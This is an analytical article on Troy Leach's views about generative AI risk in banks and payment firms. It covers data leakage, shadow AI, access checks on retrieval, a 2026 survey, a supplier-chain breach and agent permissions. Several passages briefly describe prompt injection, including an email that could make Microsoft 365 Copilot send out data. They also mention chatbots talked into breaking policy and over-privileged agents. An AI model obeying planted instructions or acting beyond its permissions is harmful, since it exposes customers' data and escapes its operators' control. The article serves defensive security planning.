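# Troy Leach on the risks of generative AI in organizations

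## Who is Troy Leach, and what has Leach said about generative AI?

Troy Leach is a cybersecurity executive who has worked mainly on security standards, first for payment cards and later for cloud computing. Since 2022 Leach has been Chief Strategy Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In September 2026 the CSA also made Leach head of the CSAI Foundation, its offshoot for AI security and safety.

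Much of Leach's recent speaking and writing concerns generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text and use to run chatbots. Leach mostly discusses the organizations that adopt these tools, especially banks and payment companies, and the sensitive data they hold. Leach wants them to adopt generative AI, starting with small trials, and to handle the risks largely by extending security standards they already follow.

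### From payment cards to AI

Leach was working at American Express when the card industry set up the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council. According to a conference biography, Terrapinn's *Troy Leach*, Leach helped establish the council, chaired its technical working group, and later became one of its first employees, serving as chief technology officer and chief standards architect. The council is responsible for PCI DSS, the security standard for organizations that handle payment card data. A shop or bank that follows PCI DSS keeps as little card data as it can, gives each account only the access it needs, and must be able to prove that it does both. Leach has also testified to the US Congress on payment security, according to the official biography, Cloud Security Alliance's *Troy Leach*.

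Leach joined the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) as an adviser in March 2022, and five months later the CSA announced Leach's promotion to Chief Strategy Officer. The CSA, founded in 2009, writes catalogs of security controls, trains and certifies security staff, and keeps the STAR Registry, a public list of cloud security assessments.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation in March 2026 as a separate charity focused on AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. Its programs include threat monitoring, guidance, training and certification. StorageNewsletter's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) lists its backers as three companies that sell security products and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Lagonsin's *Cloud Security Alliance names Troy Leach to AI body* (2026) quotes Leach,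 on taking the job, as saying that good safeguards come from people working together on outcomes that are "technically sound, operationally practical, and worthy of public trust."

### Terms that recur

If a bank clerk pastes a list of customers into a public chatbot to tidy it up, that is data leakage, because sensitive information has reached people or systems that should not have it, even if no one misuses it. It is also shadow AI if the bank never approved the chatbot or does not know that the clerk uses it. The Cloud Security Alliance treats shadow AI as similar to but riskier than "shadow IT", the older habit of using unapproved file-sharing or project software at work.

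The shared responsibility model, which comes from cloud computing, divides security duties between a cloud provider and its customer. For example, a company that rents storage relies on the provider to guard the building and the machines, but the company decides who may open the files. Problems tend to start when each side assumes the other has taken on a duty. PCI DSS has a version of this idea. Leach (2025) explains in *Tracking the Big Shifts in Cybersecurity* that an organization must keep a record of which requirements each of its service providers manages and which it manages itself.

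### AI as another layer of the cloud

Leach's outlook is best summed up by a slide heading from his November 2023 keynote, "How my background has me cautiously optimistic". The slide, in Cloud Security Alliance's *Mariner Guide to Protecting Regulated Data in Cloud and AI*, lists PCI standards, CSA standards, and "Scuba diver and water nut". The last item explains the talk's seafaring theme. Leach compares generative AI to unexplored water and security frameworks to the buoys that mark the safe channel. He recommends that organizations go through a checklist before adopting AI, as two divers do before entering the water. Its questions include whether the division of security duties suits the intended use and whether the organization can respond if something goes wrong.

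The core of the argument is on another slide, which places generative AI "in Cloud Context" using three ideas from the CSA's 2009 archive: a layered model of the cloud, shared responsibility, and frameworks of controls. In the layered model, a customer can rent bare computing power, a platform for building software, or a finished application. The provider does more of the security work at higher layers. The slide then lists questions about where generative AI belongs, including whether it is a finished service or part of an application, and whether the LLM is public or private.

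A bank whose staff use a public chatbot controls little beyond what they type into it and which account they use. A bank that runs a private model on rented machines must also protect the model, the documents it draws on and the connections between them. The slides also include a forecast that cloud infrastructure companies would be the dominant suppliers of LLMs, which is a reason to expect the cloud comparison to hold. If a bank gets its AI from the company that already stores its data, it has a contract and a list of duties to build on.

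Leach's outlook was much the same two years later. In a written interview for the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, Leach says that security professionals must view AI's spread through everyday office software "with both appreciation and caution." Leach and a colleague ran "AI Days" at which each CSA department looked for work that generative AI could speed up, and the CSA uses an AI tool to check the security questionnaires that companies submit to its registry. Leach's cautionary advice is familiar. Organizations should treat an AI system as they would any new supplier or system that touches card data, prove it on a small scale first, and add rules for it to the information security policy that PCI DSS already requires.

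Leach distinguishes generative AI from ordinary software, which gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI is "inherently probabilistic" and can surprise the people who deployed it. This also makes updates a problem. A company can often install a conventional security patch automatically, but a new version of a model may behave differently in ways that matter to the business, so Leach advises putting a fixed set of test questions to each new version and comparing the answers. Cloud standards written in 2009 had no reason to include such a test, so Leach's position is better described as building on the old standards than as relying on them.

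The position also suits the organizations that have employed Leach. Both the PCI council and the CSA exist to write standards and run programs that assess companies against them, and the closing slide of the 2023 keynote recommends the CSA's own assessment program, STAR. The advice could still be right, since Leach spent years working on payment standards and has good reason to know what standards can do. But Leach is likely to see a standards problem where a critic might see a reason to hold off on a product altogether.

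Leach is less optimistic in the 2025 guest article, which doubts the popular belief that AI will help defenders more than criminals in the near term. One slide of the 2023 keynote describes exponential growth in computing power and training data, the new capabilities that emerge as a result, and the next leading models, which are coming "sooner than expected". It calls for new safety practices, "possibly adapted from Bio Lab Safety Levels". Biology laboratories use graded levels of containment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. For AI, this would presumably mean stricter precautions for more capable models. The slide does not define the levels or specify who would assign them.

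Neither the interview nor the guest article of 2025 returns to the idea, so there is too little evidence to call it a settled part of Leach's thinking. The CSA itself has gone further. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports the launch of the Catastrophic Risk Annex at the foundation Leach now heads. The annex is a set of controls for auditing the most advanced models with existential threats in mind. It is a CSA project that predates Leach's appointment.

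### The keynote, the interview and the survey

Most of what Leach has said about generative AI appears in three sources, which differ considerably in how much of their content is Leach's own.

Leach gave the keynote at a customer conference that the security company Qualys opened on November 7, 2023. Qualys published his slides along with those of the other speakers. The slides list topics without the reasoning, and some are standard CSA material about its mission and projects, so a bullet point is weak evidence of what Leach argued on the day. The webinar site BrightTALK lists a talk by Leach under the same title, and a video interview from the conference, Techstrong TV's *Navigating Uncharted Technological Waters with Troy Leach* (2023), covers the same nautical comparison. Quotations from the keynote, here and in later sections, come from the slides, not a transcript.

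The 2025 interview is the best source for Leach's own opinions, because it gives full answers in the first person. It is much weaker evidence that those opinions are correct. The PCI Security Standards Council interviewed its own former technology chief for readers who work in payment security, and did not press Leach on any answer. Leach also gives no names or numbers for the examples of failure, such as chatbots that customers talked into breaking company policy.

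The third source contains many figures, but they are not Leach's alone. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* on June 8, 2026. The CSA's press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), calls Leach "a lead author". The version distributed by the report's sponsor, *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026), lists Leach first among 17 contributors. Leach comments individually only in the press release, saying that finance is "speeding toward autonomous AI-driven operations" and that its controls must mature as fast.

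The CSA ran the 27-question survey online from January 15 to March 1, 2026, and received 340 responses. The respondents were volunteers whom the CSA found through its membership, its financial services working group, partner organizations and industry events. On the entry page, Cloud Security Alliance's *State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services*, the CSA promised anonymity, estimated that the survey would take ten minutes and offered a prize draw for gift cards and an exam token. About 37 percent of respondents came from banks and credit unions and 19 percent from financial technology companies; the rest included insurers, investment managers, cloud providers and regulators. Some 60 percent were managers or staff-level practitioners, and 38 percent were directors or above. Their employers ranged in size from under 100 people to more than 10,000.

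The 340 respondents were volunteers, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about five percentage points, doesn't apply. People who belong to a cloud security association also probably think about cloud security more than their colleagues do. The report acknowledges this limitation and describes its figures as "directional indicators". But it often reports a share of respondents as a share of "organizations", although several anonymous respondents could work for the same bank. Nearly a third of respondents also skipped the question on AI security incidents, so one of the survey's most quoted results is based on perhaps 230 answers.

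The CSA planned to check its interpretation through focus groups in late March and early April, followed by an open review of the draft, according to *Financial Services Industry*, the web page of a CSA working group that Leach helps to lead. But it invited focus group participants from its own financial services committees and mailing lists, so they could catch a misreading of the industry more easily than they could correct for who had answered.

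The survey was commissioned by Anjuna, a security company that sells confidential computing, a technique that processes data inside a protected area of a chip so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The Cloud Security Alliance report recommends the technique for three uses: payments by AI agents, protecting AI security tools, and running AI on regulated data. One of the 17 contributors is labeled "Anjuna collaborator". However, confidential computing is not among the four technical controls that the report says deserve immediate attention, and Leach's slides had already mentioned it favorably in 2023. The sponsorship is a reason to discount the three recommendations. It matters less for the survey answers about data leakage, the AI risk respondents named most often, or about suppliers and agents.

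The report's authorship is less clear than its list of names suggests, so its wording can't safely be quoted as Leach's. A CSA AI agent "paired with human expert review" produced the closing analysis, "Seven Defining Trends", which contains no new data. (The press release uses the phrase "seven defining trends" for a different list, the findings in the executive summary.) The title page of Anjuna's version also describes the text as a "condensed editorial rewrite" of an "uploaded" report, and some passages refer to "the report" as if it were a separate document.

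At least one headline figure is also wrong. The executive summary puts strong or moderate support from senior leaders at 91 percent, but in the body of the report 43 percent call that support strong and 38 percent moderate, which makes 81. Another 16 percent report limited or no support, so 91 would push the total past 100. The error looks like a simple slip, but it got through the review and into the press release. Where the summary and the body disagree, the body's figures are the ones to use.

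## How does sensitive data leak through everyday use of AI?

In the 2026 survey report, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that with AI, as with the cloud, "the primary risk is a data problem". It thinks that, for now, financial firms have less to fear from attacks on their AI models than from ordinary work, in which staff give sensitive data to an AI tool or the tool shows data to someone who should not see it.

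That wording comes from the report, but Leach had raised parts of the idea earlier. On one slide in the 2023 keynote, he asks how to minimize "3rd Party Retention of sensitive data", meaning suppliers that keep what their customers type. He also asks, "How do you eliminate parts of a dataset?" Another of the Cloud Security Alliance slides lists "Sensitive Data Exposed" last of eight items under the heading "Adversaries already in the wild", after phishing and chatbots built for fraud. So in 2023 Leach presented leakage at least partly as the work of criminals.

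By the 2025 interview with the PCI Security Standards Council, Leach was more concerned with office software. Suppliers were building AI into word processors, file stores and messaging channels, and Leach warned that smoother integration meant greater exposure for organizations that "fail to segment data properly". Segmenting data means keeping it in separate compartments, as a shop does when it isolates its card systems from the rest of its network. Many offices have never done this with their documents. They have relied on nobody having time to look through every shared folder, but an AI assistant can search them all in seconds.

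### Prompts, chat history and training data

The simplest way to leak sensitive data is through a prompt. When an employee pastes text into a chatbot or uploads a file, the data goes to the AI company's servers, which may keep a copy. A security chief who answered the survey described staff who did not know their firm's AI policy and put customer records into a public LLM to check that two sets of records agreed. The security team noticed quickly, but the records had already left the firm.

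Chat history makes the exposure last longer, because anyone who later gets into the account can read the pasted records and the answers about them. It also creates a legal problem. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) describes how prompts and answers can count as business records that a firm must preserve for a lawsuit, which it cannot do if it does not know the tool is being used.

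Sensitive data can also leak more slowly, through training. A company may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents, so that it knows the company's products or writes in its style. The model may later reproduce pieces of those documents. An attacker can also try to reconstruct sensitive data by studying the model's answers, without opening the original files. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes this technique, which is called a model inversion attack.

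Leach's question about eliminating parts of a dataset is hardest to answer once a model has been fine-tuned on the data. A database administrator can delete a customer's row, but fine-tuning spreads that row's influence across the numbers that make up the model, and deleting the source file does not change them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which takes time and money.

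Fine-tuning also makes it harder to control who sees what. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes allowing a person to use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document used to train it. The paper concedes that almost nobody might then be able to use a model trained on all of a company's private files. A company can avoid this by leaving private files out of training and looking them up when someone asks a question.

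### RAG and the personnel file

This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents from an organization's files and gives them to a model before it answers. In a common version, software splits the files into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt. The measure of closeness does not depend on who is asking.

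Suppose a bank teller asks the bank's AI assistant, "Can I be refused a pay rise after a warning?" The staff handbook has a paragraph on this, but the closest match is a note in a colleague's personnel file, which records that the bank refused the colleague a raise after a written warning for lateness. The teller has no right to open that file, but the indexing software read it because the bank gave the software an account that can read everything. The model receives both passages and uses the colleague's case as an illustration in its answer, so a reasonable question exposes the colleague's record without anyone attacking the bank.

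An access check between the search and the model would stop this. When the software indexes a file, it stores a list of who may open the file alongside each passage. When the teller asks the question, the system checks those lists and drops every passage the teller may not read. The model receives the handbook paragraph without the personnel note, so it cannot reveal what the note says.

Checks at other points don't work as well. A login check lets in the teller, who is a real employee. Telling the model to keep personnel matters confidential comes too late, because the model already has the text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary permission rules do little to constrain what a model writes after that point.

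*AGL-1* (2026), a paper on governing AI inside companies, calls the fix "identity-aware retrieval". It also proposes logging, for each decision, who asked, which documents the search found, and why the system allowed, denied or redacted them. Someone used to PCI DSS would recognize both the limit on access and the proof of it.

Group conversations need a further check. If a personnel manager asks the assistant the same question in a channel that the teller also reads, the manager's permission is not enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* therefore requires that everyone who will receive the answer be allowed to see the information used to produce it. However, access and privacy controls for RAG commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding the right document, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

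The larger weakness is that the check relies on correct permissions. Microsoft advertises that its Copilot assistant honors a company's existing permissions, but it also warns customers that employees often save critical files without noticing who else can open the folder. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites an estimate by Concentric AI, a data security vendor, that 16 percent of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 account is open to too many people. If someone had left the personnel file in a folder the whole bank could read, the check would have let it through. The teller could have opened the file before the assistant existed, but only by stumbling on it.

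This is the practical case for data classification, which means labeling data by sensitivity and controlling access to match. Microsoft, for instance, suggests marking documents that contain salaries "Highly Confidential". The CSA report treats classification as a prerequisite for governing AI well, and 26 percent of respondents named gaps in classification and policy as a barrier to better cloud security. The report also calls this gap a "root cause" of worries about leakage, which is reasonable, but it does not show that firms with poor labeling had more leaks.

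### What the 61 percent measures

The survey asked respondents to pick the three greatest security risks of using AI. Sixty-one percent picked leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means. Excessive permissions for AI agents and tools came next at 33 percent, followed by unauthorized access or exfiltration (the removal of data) through RAG at 27 percent. Twenty-three percent picked disclosure through a model's behavior, which includes leaks of training data, and 19 percent picked prompt injection. Only 3 percent picked theft of the model itself.

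Each respondent had three choices, so leakage may have been the third choice of many of the 61 percent who picked it. The shares in the report add up to about 281 percent, which means leakage received a little over a fifth of all choices. Leakage, RAG and model behavior together received about two fifths, making data the largest group of concerns. Permissions, monitoring and outside attacks account for many of the rest.

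The wording of the options may also have favored "other means," which covers almost any way data can escape, while prompt injection is one specific technique that some respondents may not have known well. The question also measured only concern, not how often leaks happen or how much harm they do.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that prompt injection can itself leak data. In prompt injection, text planted in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, which may be to reveal data. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider's email make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. There was no sign that criminals had used the flaw.

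A respondent worried about such a case could reasonably have chosen either answer. The access check in the bank example would not have been enough either, because the assistant was working for a user who was allowed to see the data. A bank that used the figures of 61 and 19 to guide its spending could end up with well-labeled files but no defense against planted instructions.

### Staff, approved software and shadow AI

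The staff who pasted customer records into a public LLM were using shadow AI in its familiar form. Shadow AI is harder to notice in software the organization has already approved. For example, a bank reviews a product and signs a contract, and a year later the supplier adds an AI feature. Employees then use the feature on company data, even though the bank's supplier review never covered it.

In March 2026, Obsidian Security, which sells protection for online business software, observed 69,749 interactions in which people used built-in AI features with corporate data. Obsidian says most would have gone unnoticed without detection inside the browser. The CSA survey report, which cites this count, does not give the number of users or companies involved, so the count shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Netskope, another security vendor, finds that built-in features make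 AI use in finance harder to control and that employees' personal and company use of AI still overlap.

One respondent's employer has set up a central gateway for employees' requests to AI models, where the company can block account numbers, log requests and decide which models to allow. The respondent says this lets the company "harness innovation" while following strict rules on data loss. A gateway would probably have caught the customer records if the staff had been on the company network. It would offer less protection when employees use their own phones, or when an AI feature runs on a software supplier's servers and its requests bypass the gateway.

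### Bans and approved tools

Employees use shadow AI because it helps them. An article on the Cloud Security Alliance website, not by Leach, cites a 2025 KPMG survey which found that nearly half of US workers were using AI at work in unauthorized ways, often because the unauthorized tools were faster and easier. Banning the tools doesn't change that, and it gives people a reason to hide their use.

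Leach's work at the CSA suggests that approved tools could help prevent leaks. At the "AI Days" workshops, the IT team used AI to write code and database queries, and the marketing team built AI personas to refine its messages. Staff liked the workshops and asked for more. An employee who has practiced with a good approved tool has less reason to paste work into a private account. But Leach described the workshops as a way to encourage adoption and offered no evidence that they reduced leaks.

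The CSA built internal bots that collect its knowledge and present it to all staff. This is safe enough for the CSA because it publishes much of what it knows, but a bank that did the same without access checks would have the personnel-file problem throughout the company. Leach's own warning about seamless AI implies that approved tools can create a new kind of leakage even as they reduce another.

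A ban still makes sense for some data. A bank can forbid staff to put card numbers into any chatbot and give them an approved assistant for everything else. Leach's advice to "codify everything in an AI policy" allows for such a ban, but a policy works only if people know about it, and the staff in the reconciliation case did not know theirs. Few companies check compliance either. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 37 percent of the breached organizations it studied had AI governance policies, and that only about a third of those regularly looked for unapproved AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that the share with a finished policy had fallen to 32 percent by the 2026 edition.

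### A test against real breaches

IBM's annual study is better evidence on data leaks than a survey of concerns, because every organization in it has had a breach. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Security incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier. These breaches cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Of the shadow AI incidents, 49 percent led to data loss or compromise and 42 percent disrupted operations. In the 2025 edition, 65 percent of shadow AI breaches exposed customers' personal data, compared with 53 percent of all breaches.

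These results support the CSA on an important point, since data loss is the most commonly reported harm in security incidents involving unapproved AI, and the data often belongs to customers.

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43 percent as a share of security incidents, while ComplexDiscovery treats it as a share of the organizations studied. The question printed in the 2025 edition was "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" A company could answer yes even if shadow AI had nothing to do with the breach that put it in the study. The study also covers only companies that had a breach, so the figure does not mean that 43 percent of all companies have had such an incident.

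The jump from 20 percent also does not necessarily mean that the rate doubled in the world at large. IBM's research partner, the Ponemon Institute, uses a new, non-random sample each year. The answers are self-reported, and companies may have become better at spotting unapproved tools. IBM also sells the kind of security products its findings favor.

The study gives the least support to the most important part of the thesis, that ordinary use is a greater danger than attack. Its published figures do not separate shadow AI incidents in which an employee carelessly pasted data into a tool from those in which a criminal exploited a badly protected one. They also leave out everyday leaks that nobody notices or counts as a breach.

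Attacks on companies' AI systems are also becoming more common in IBM's samples. About 21 percent of breached organizations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application in 2026, up from 13 percent. Among organizations with such incidents in the 2025 edition, 17 percent, or only about 13 organizations, reported prompt injection. IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident in 2026 at $5.89 million, above its figure for shadow AI. Of the organizations with AI-related breaches, 92 percent lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. This fits Leach's emphasis on traditional control over who can access what, even where an attacker was involved.

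### The 71 percent figure

At a 2025 conference for university finance and technology staff, Leach said that 71 percent of companies that deployed AI without strong oversight had at least one significant incident within a year. This comes from the organizer's summary, TouchNet's *6 Themes to take away from COMTEC 2025* (2025), which credits the figure to "MIT Sloan, 2024".

Searches turn up no MIT Sloan study with that finding. The nearest match is a June 2023 report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. According to Facilities Dive, it found that more than 70 percent of organizations were struggling to keep up with the risks of AI. That is different from suffering a significant incident within a year, and the report's date doesn't match either. BCG (2023) describes a survey of 1,240 respondents at large organizations and highlights another statistic, that 55 percent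 of AI failures came from outside suppliers' tools.

The 71 percent figure may come from the 2023 finding, garbled before it reached the conference, from TouchNet misreporting what Leach said, or from an original source that is hard to find. In the CSA's own survey, 20 percent of respondents reported an AI-related incident and another 21 percent were unsure. That survey did not look separately at companies with weak oversight, so it cannot disprove the 71 percent figure. But without a traceable source, the figure is not evidence of how often AI goes wrong.

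## What risks come from suppliers' models, cloud services and AI agents?

Leach's main tool for dealing with AI suppliers is the shared responsibility model. Cloud computing usually involves two parties, the provider and its customer, but an AI product often involves at least three. One company trains the model, another rents out the machines that run it, and a third, such as a bank or shop, offers the product to customers. Each additional company makes it easier for a duty to be neglected because everyone assumes someone else is responsible for it.

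### Dividing the duties

The division of responsibility between supplier and customer depends largely on the answers to two questions on the Cloud Security Alliance slides from Leach's 2023 keynote: "GenAI SaaS or Application?" and "Public/Private LLMs?" SaaS (software as a service) is a finished program that a supplier runs and customers use over the internet.

Consider a bank that wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about mortgages. It could buy a finished assistant from a model maker, or build its own application around a private copy of a model on rented machines. The slides leave the answers open, but the duties would probably fall roughly like this:

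| Duty | Finished assistant | Bank's own application |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous behavior before release | Model maker | Model maker |
| Guard the machines | Cloud host | Cloud host |
| Decide which files the assistant may read | Bank | Bank |
| Enforce that decision at every question | Model maker | Bank |
| Delete old conversations | Model maker, if the contract requires it | Bank |
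| Choose when to switch to a new version of the model | Model maker | Bank |
| Check that answers follow the bank's lending rules | Bank | Bank |
| Answer to customers and regulators for failures | Bank | Bank |

The last row is the same in both columns. According to the Cloud Security Alliance survey report, liability stays with the regulated firm even when it delegates a task to an AI agent. A bank that buys the finished assistant has less work to do, but it is still responsible for work it can't see, such as deleting old conversations.

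Leach's "AI Pre-Dive Buddy Check" is meant to catch gaps of this kind before launch. In the diving version, two divers inspect each other's buoyancy vest, weights, releases and air, in that order, then take a final look. Leach's version covers the division of duties, the plan for emergencies, and whether the organization has accounted for its environment, set up the right technology correctly, and got its business units, partners and assessor ready. It also covers whether the organization will "check most vital controls often". For the mortgage assistant, that could mean trying every week to make it reveal another customer's file.

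The diving comparison is imperfect because a diver can check a partner's air valve by hand, but a bank can't inspect how a model maker trained its model, and a small bank has little power to demand access. Banks have to rely on questionnaires, outside assessments and the contract. Leach seems to think that organizations and their suppliers should work out the division of responsibility together. The PCI Security Standards Council advertised an AI-themed talk by him for its 2025 Europe meeting, titled "It's Not You, It's Us", on building a shared responsibility model with service providers.

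### Cloud suppliers and AI suppliers in the survey

In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey, 55 percent of respondents listed third-party risks and supply chain attacks among the three greatest risks to their cloud infrastructure. These reach a firm through its suppliers or their suppliers. Misconfiguration came next at 52 percent. A typical case is a customer accidentally leaving a storage folder open to the internet, which can happen however well the provider runs its machines.

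These risks affect a great deal of sensitive data. Sixty-four percent of respondents said their organizations store or process regulated financial data in public cloud services, and another 18 percent planned to do so within 18 months. The share with no such plans fell from 25 percent in 2023 to 18 percent.

When asked about AI, only 10 percent of respondents put risk from AI suppliers among their top three. This doesn't show that they trust AI companies more than cloud companies, because the AI question had at least 14 possible answers, several of which described harm that a supplier could cause. Someone who feared that a chatbot company would lose the bank's data, for example, could have picked data leakage, which 61 percent of respondents chose. Respondents had also lived through well-known failures of ordinary suppliers, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed an estimated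 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, but by early 2026 there had been no AI failure of that size.

The report's closing analysis makes the comparison less clear by calling the 55 percent figure "third-party concentration". That term means many firms depending on the same few suppliers, but respondents had picked a much broader option.

Firms are making some preparations in case they need to leave a supplier. Forty-eight percent of respondents had changed their cloud strategy in the previous year, and 37 percent of that group had introduced exit or contingency plans. That is about 18 percent of the whole sample, although the report at one point gives 37 percent "of respondents". The report links the plans partly to DORA, a European Union law that since January 2025 has required financial firms to plan how they would leave technology suppliers. It also recommends exit plans for critical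 AI services. Those will be harder to write because a replacement model will produce different answers to the same questions, whereas a bank's files can be moved to another host unchanged.

### The Fireworks and Notion case

A breach in the fall of 2026 showed that a failure can start far down the supply chain. Notion sells workspace software with a built-in AI assistant. It used another company, Fireworks AI, to run some of its models and to sort users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. To a bank that uses Notion, Fireworks is a supplier's supplier.

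Fireworks, an AI company, discovered a breach on October 6. Citing the company's notice, Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had another on October 24, after criminals attacked one of its own suppliers, a cloud provider that hosted its research machines.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes what happened next. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that criminals had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the criminals might also have reached customer data, and on November 9 Notion wrote to the affected customers. The exposed data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces, and most transcripts had no label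 showing who wrote them. According to Gonzales's *Notion Breach Fallout* (2026), Notion had also reported by November 17 that keys to other companies' services were exposed.

The companies confirmed that a supplier's supplier was breached and that customers' chats were exposed. Notion did not identify in its notice which of the two breaches exposed the chats, so it is unclear whether they leaked through Fireworks' cloud provider.

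Notion's contract barred Fireworks from keeping the data, but Notion found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (statement quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). This failure to delete data is the most useful detail for testing Leach's approach. Fireworks maintains that its ordinary service for running models keeps nothing by default, and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers from that service (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

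Both accounts could be true if Notion sent the chats as batch files, which Fireworks has to store in order to process. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that, according to Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, the company's no-retention setting does not erase batch files a customer has already uploaded. Customers must delete those themselves. In that case, each company thought the other was responsible for deleting the files, a misunderstanding that a shared responsibility model is meant to prevent.

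A written division of duties would have helped only if it had covered each service separately and someone had checked it. If a bank had asked Notion about retention, Notion could have given a wrong answer in good faith. It would have been safer for the bank to keep sensitive material out of the chats.

Suppliers' own suppliers had been breached before. OpenAI's *Mixpanel incident* describes a November 2025 attack on a company that OpenAI used for web analytics. The attacker took limited information about some of OpenAI's business users, but no chats or passwords.

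### When a supplier changes the model

A supplier can also cause problems by improving its product, even if nobody attacks it. A bank's software usually calls a model by name, and the supplier may release a new version under the same name. It may also change the model's hidden instructions or the filter that blocks unsafe answers. The bank's code stays the same, but an assistant that used to refuse to estimate a customer's interest rate may start giving estimates. The model maker can't list every such change in advance, because training affects many behaviors at once and nobody has tested them all.

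Leach recommends running a small pilot to learn which questions matter, then asking each new version a fixed set of baseline questions to check whether the answers have changed. In the interview with the PCI Security Standards Council, he adds that the pilot should run for long enough and that people inside the company should watch how the AI behaves.

This works well for large changes. If the new version quotes interest rates every time, one test question will reveal it. Rare faults are much harder to find, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an update makes the assistant break a lending rule in 2 percent of its answers to a certain question. A tester who asks the question once has a 98 percent chance of missing the fault, and would have to ask it about 150 times to bring that chance below 5 percent (0.98^150 ≈ 0.048). For a fault that appears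 once in a thousand answers, the tester would have to ask about 3,000 times.

It takes even more tests to show that a fault has become more common. If the old version failed 1 percent of the time and the new one fails 2 percent, a tester needs roughly 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Software can easily ask that many questions, but the bank still has to decide which answers are wrong by marking each one against a rule, such as "never promises approval". Comparing the wording doesn't work because almost every answer will have harmless differences.

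In one of his 2023 slides, Leach asks what the model's "temperature" should be. This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and lowering it makes answers more consistent. It doesn't limit what customers type, however. Leach's example of failure is the chatbot that customers got to break company policy, and a fixed list of such tricks includes only those that someone thought of in advance. A bank can narrow the gap by adding each new failure to the list.

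The bank should also rerun its list of questions on a schedule, since the supplier of a finished assistant may not announce every change. The Cloud Security Alliance wants cloud providers to be more open about model updates and warns that short notice causes serious problems for regulated firms. Leach's remedy is a sensible minimum, but asking each question once shows a bank very little about rare mistakes, even if all the answers are as expected.

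### What an agent can reach

An AI agent can take a wrong action. In the 2025 interview, Leach warns that organizations check an employee's identity carefully but forget to ask what the employee's agent can open or do. The result is "over-privileged agents with little governance".

For example, suppose a loan officer who is allowed to read only local loans logs in with a password and a fingerprint, then asks an agent to draft a letter to a borrower. The agent works through an account that the IT department set up in a hurry, which can read and change every loan in the bank. Although the bank has verified the officer's identity, a badly worded request could still lead the agent to alter a loan that the officer has no right to see.

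The agent's account is a non-human identity, which is an account, key or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. The Cloud Security Alliance report cites a vendor's estimate that finance has 96 of these for every human identity. Stolen ones can do a lot of damage. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, traced an attack to a key it had issued to Fireworks. The key opened a store of records from coding agents, which contained more credentials. These led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours.

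In the survey, 62 percent of respondents said their organization used AI agents, and 33 percent put excessive permissions or weak authorization for agents and tools among their top three AI risks. The definition of an agent was broad enough to include simple bots. Among organizations using agents, 7 percent gave them no autonomy, 55 percent had humans actively overseeing them, 33 percent let them act alone in low-risk situations, and 5 percent let them act alone on critical matters. The report later treats this last group as an early sign of risk to the whole financial system. It describes the group as 5 percent "of respondents", but the figure is 5 percent of those using agents, or about 3 percent of respondents.

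The report's recommended controls are close to what PCI DSS already requires for human users. Under least privilege, the letter-writing agent could read only one borrower's file and could not change it. Under an expiring permission, that access would end when the letter was finished, so a key stolen the next day would be useless. An action log would record what the agent opened and which officer it was working for. The agent would need its own identity for this, because if it used the officer's login, the log would show its actions as the officer's.

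Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a clerk with a job description, because people value agents for taking on tasks that nobody planned for. If the permissions are too tight, the agent keeps failing and staff ask for wider ones. Granting access separately for each task and requiring human approval for anything irreversible both help, but they use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

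### When an agent pays

Payments are the clearest test of these controls. In the survey, 85 percent of respondents expected consumers to use agents that make payments without the consumer taking part at the time, and 65 percent thought this would need an entirely new authorization model. These forecasts come from people who work in the field and don't show how many consumers want such a service.

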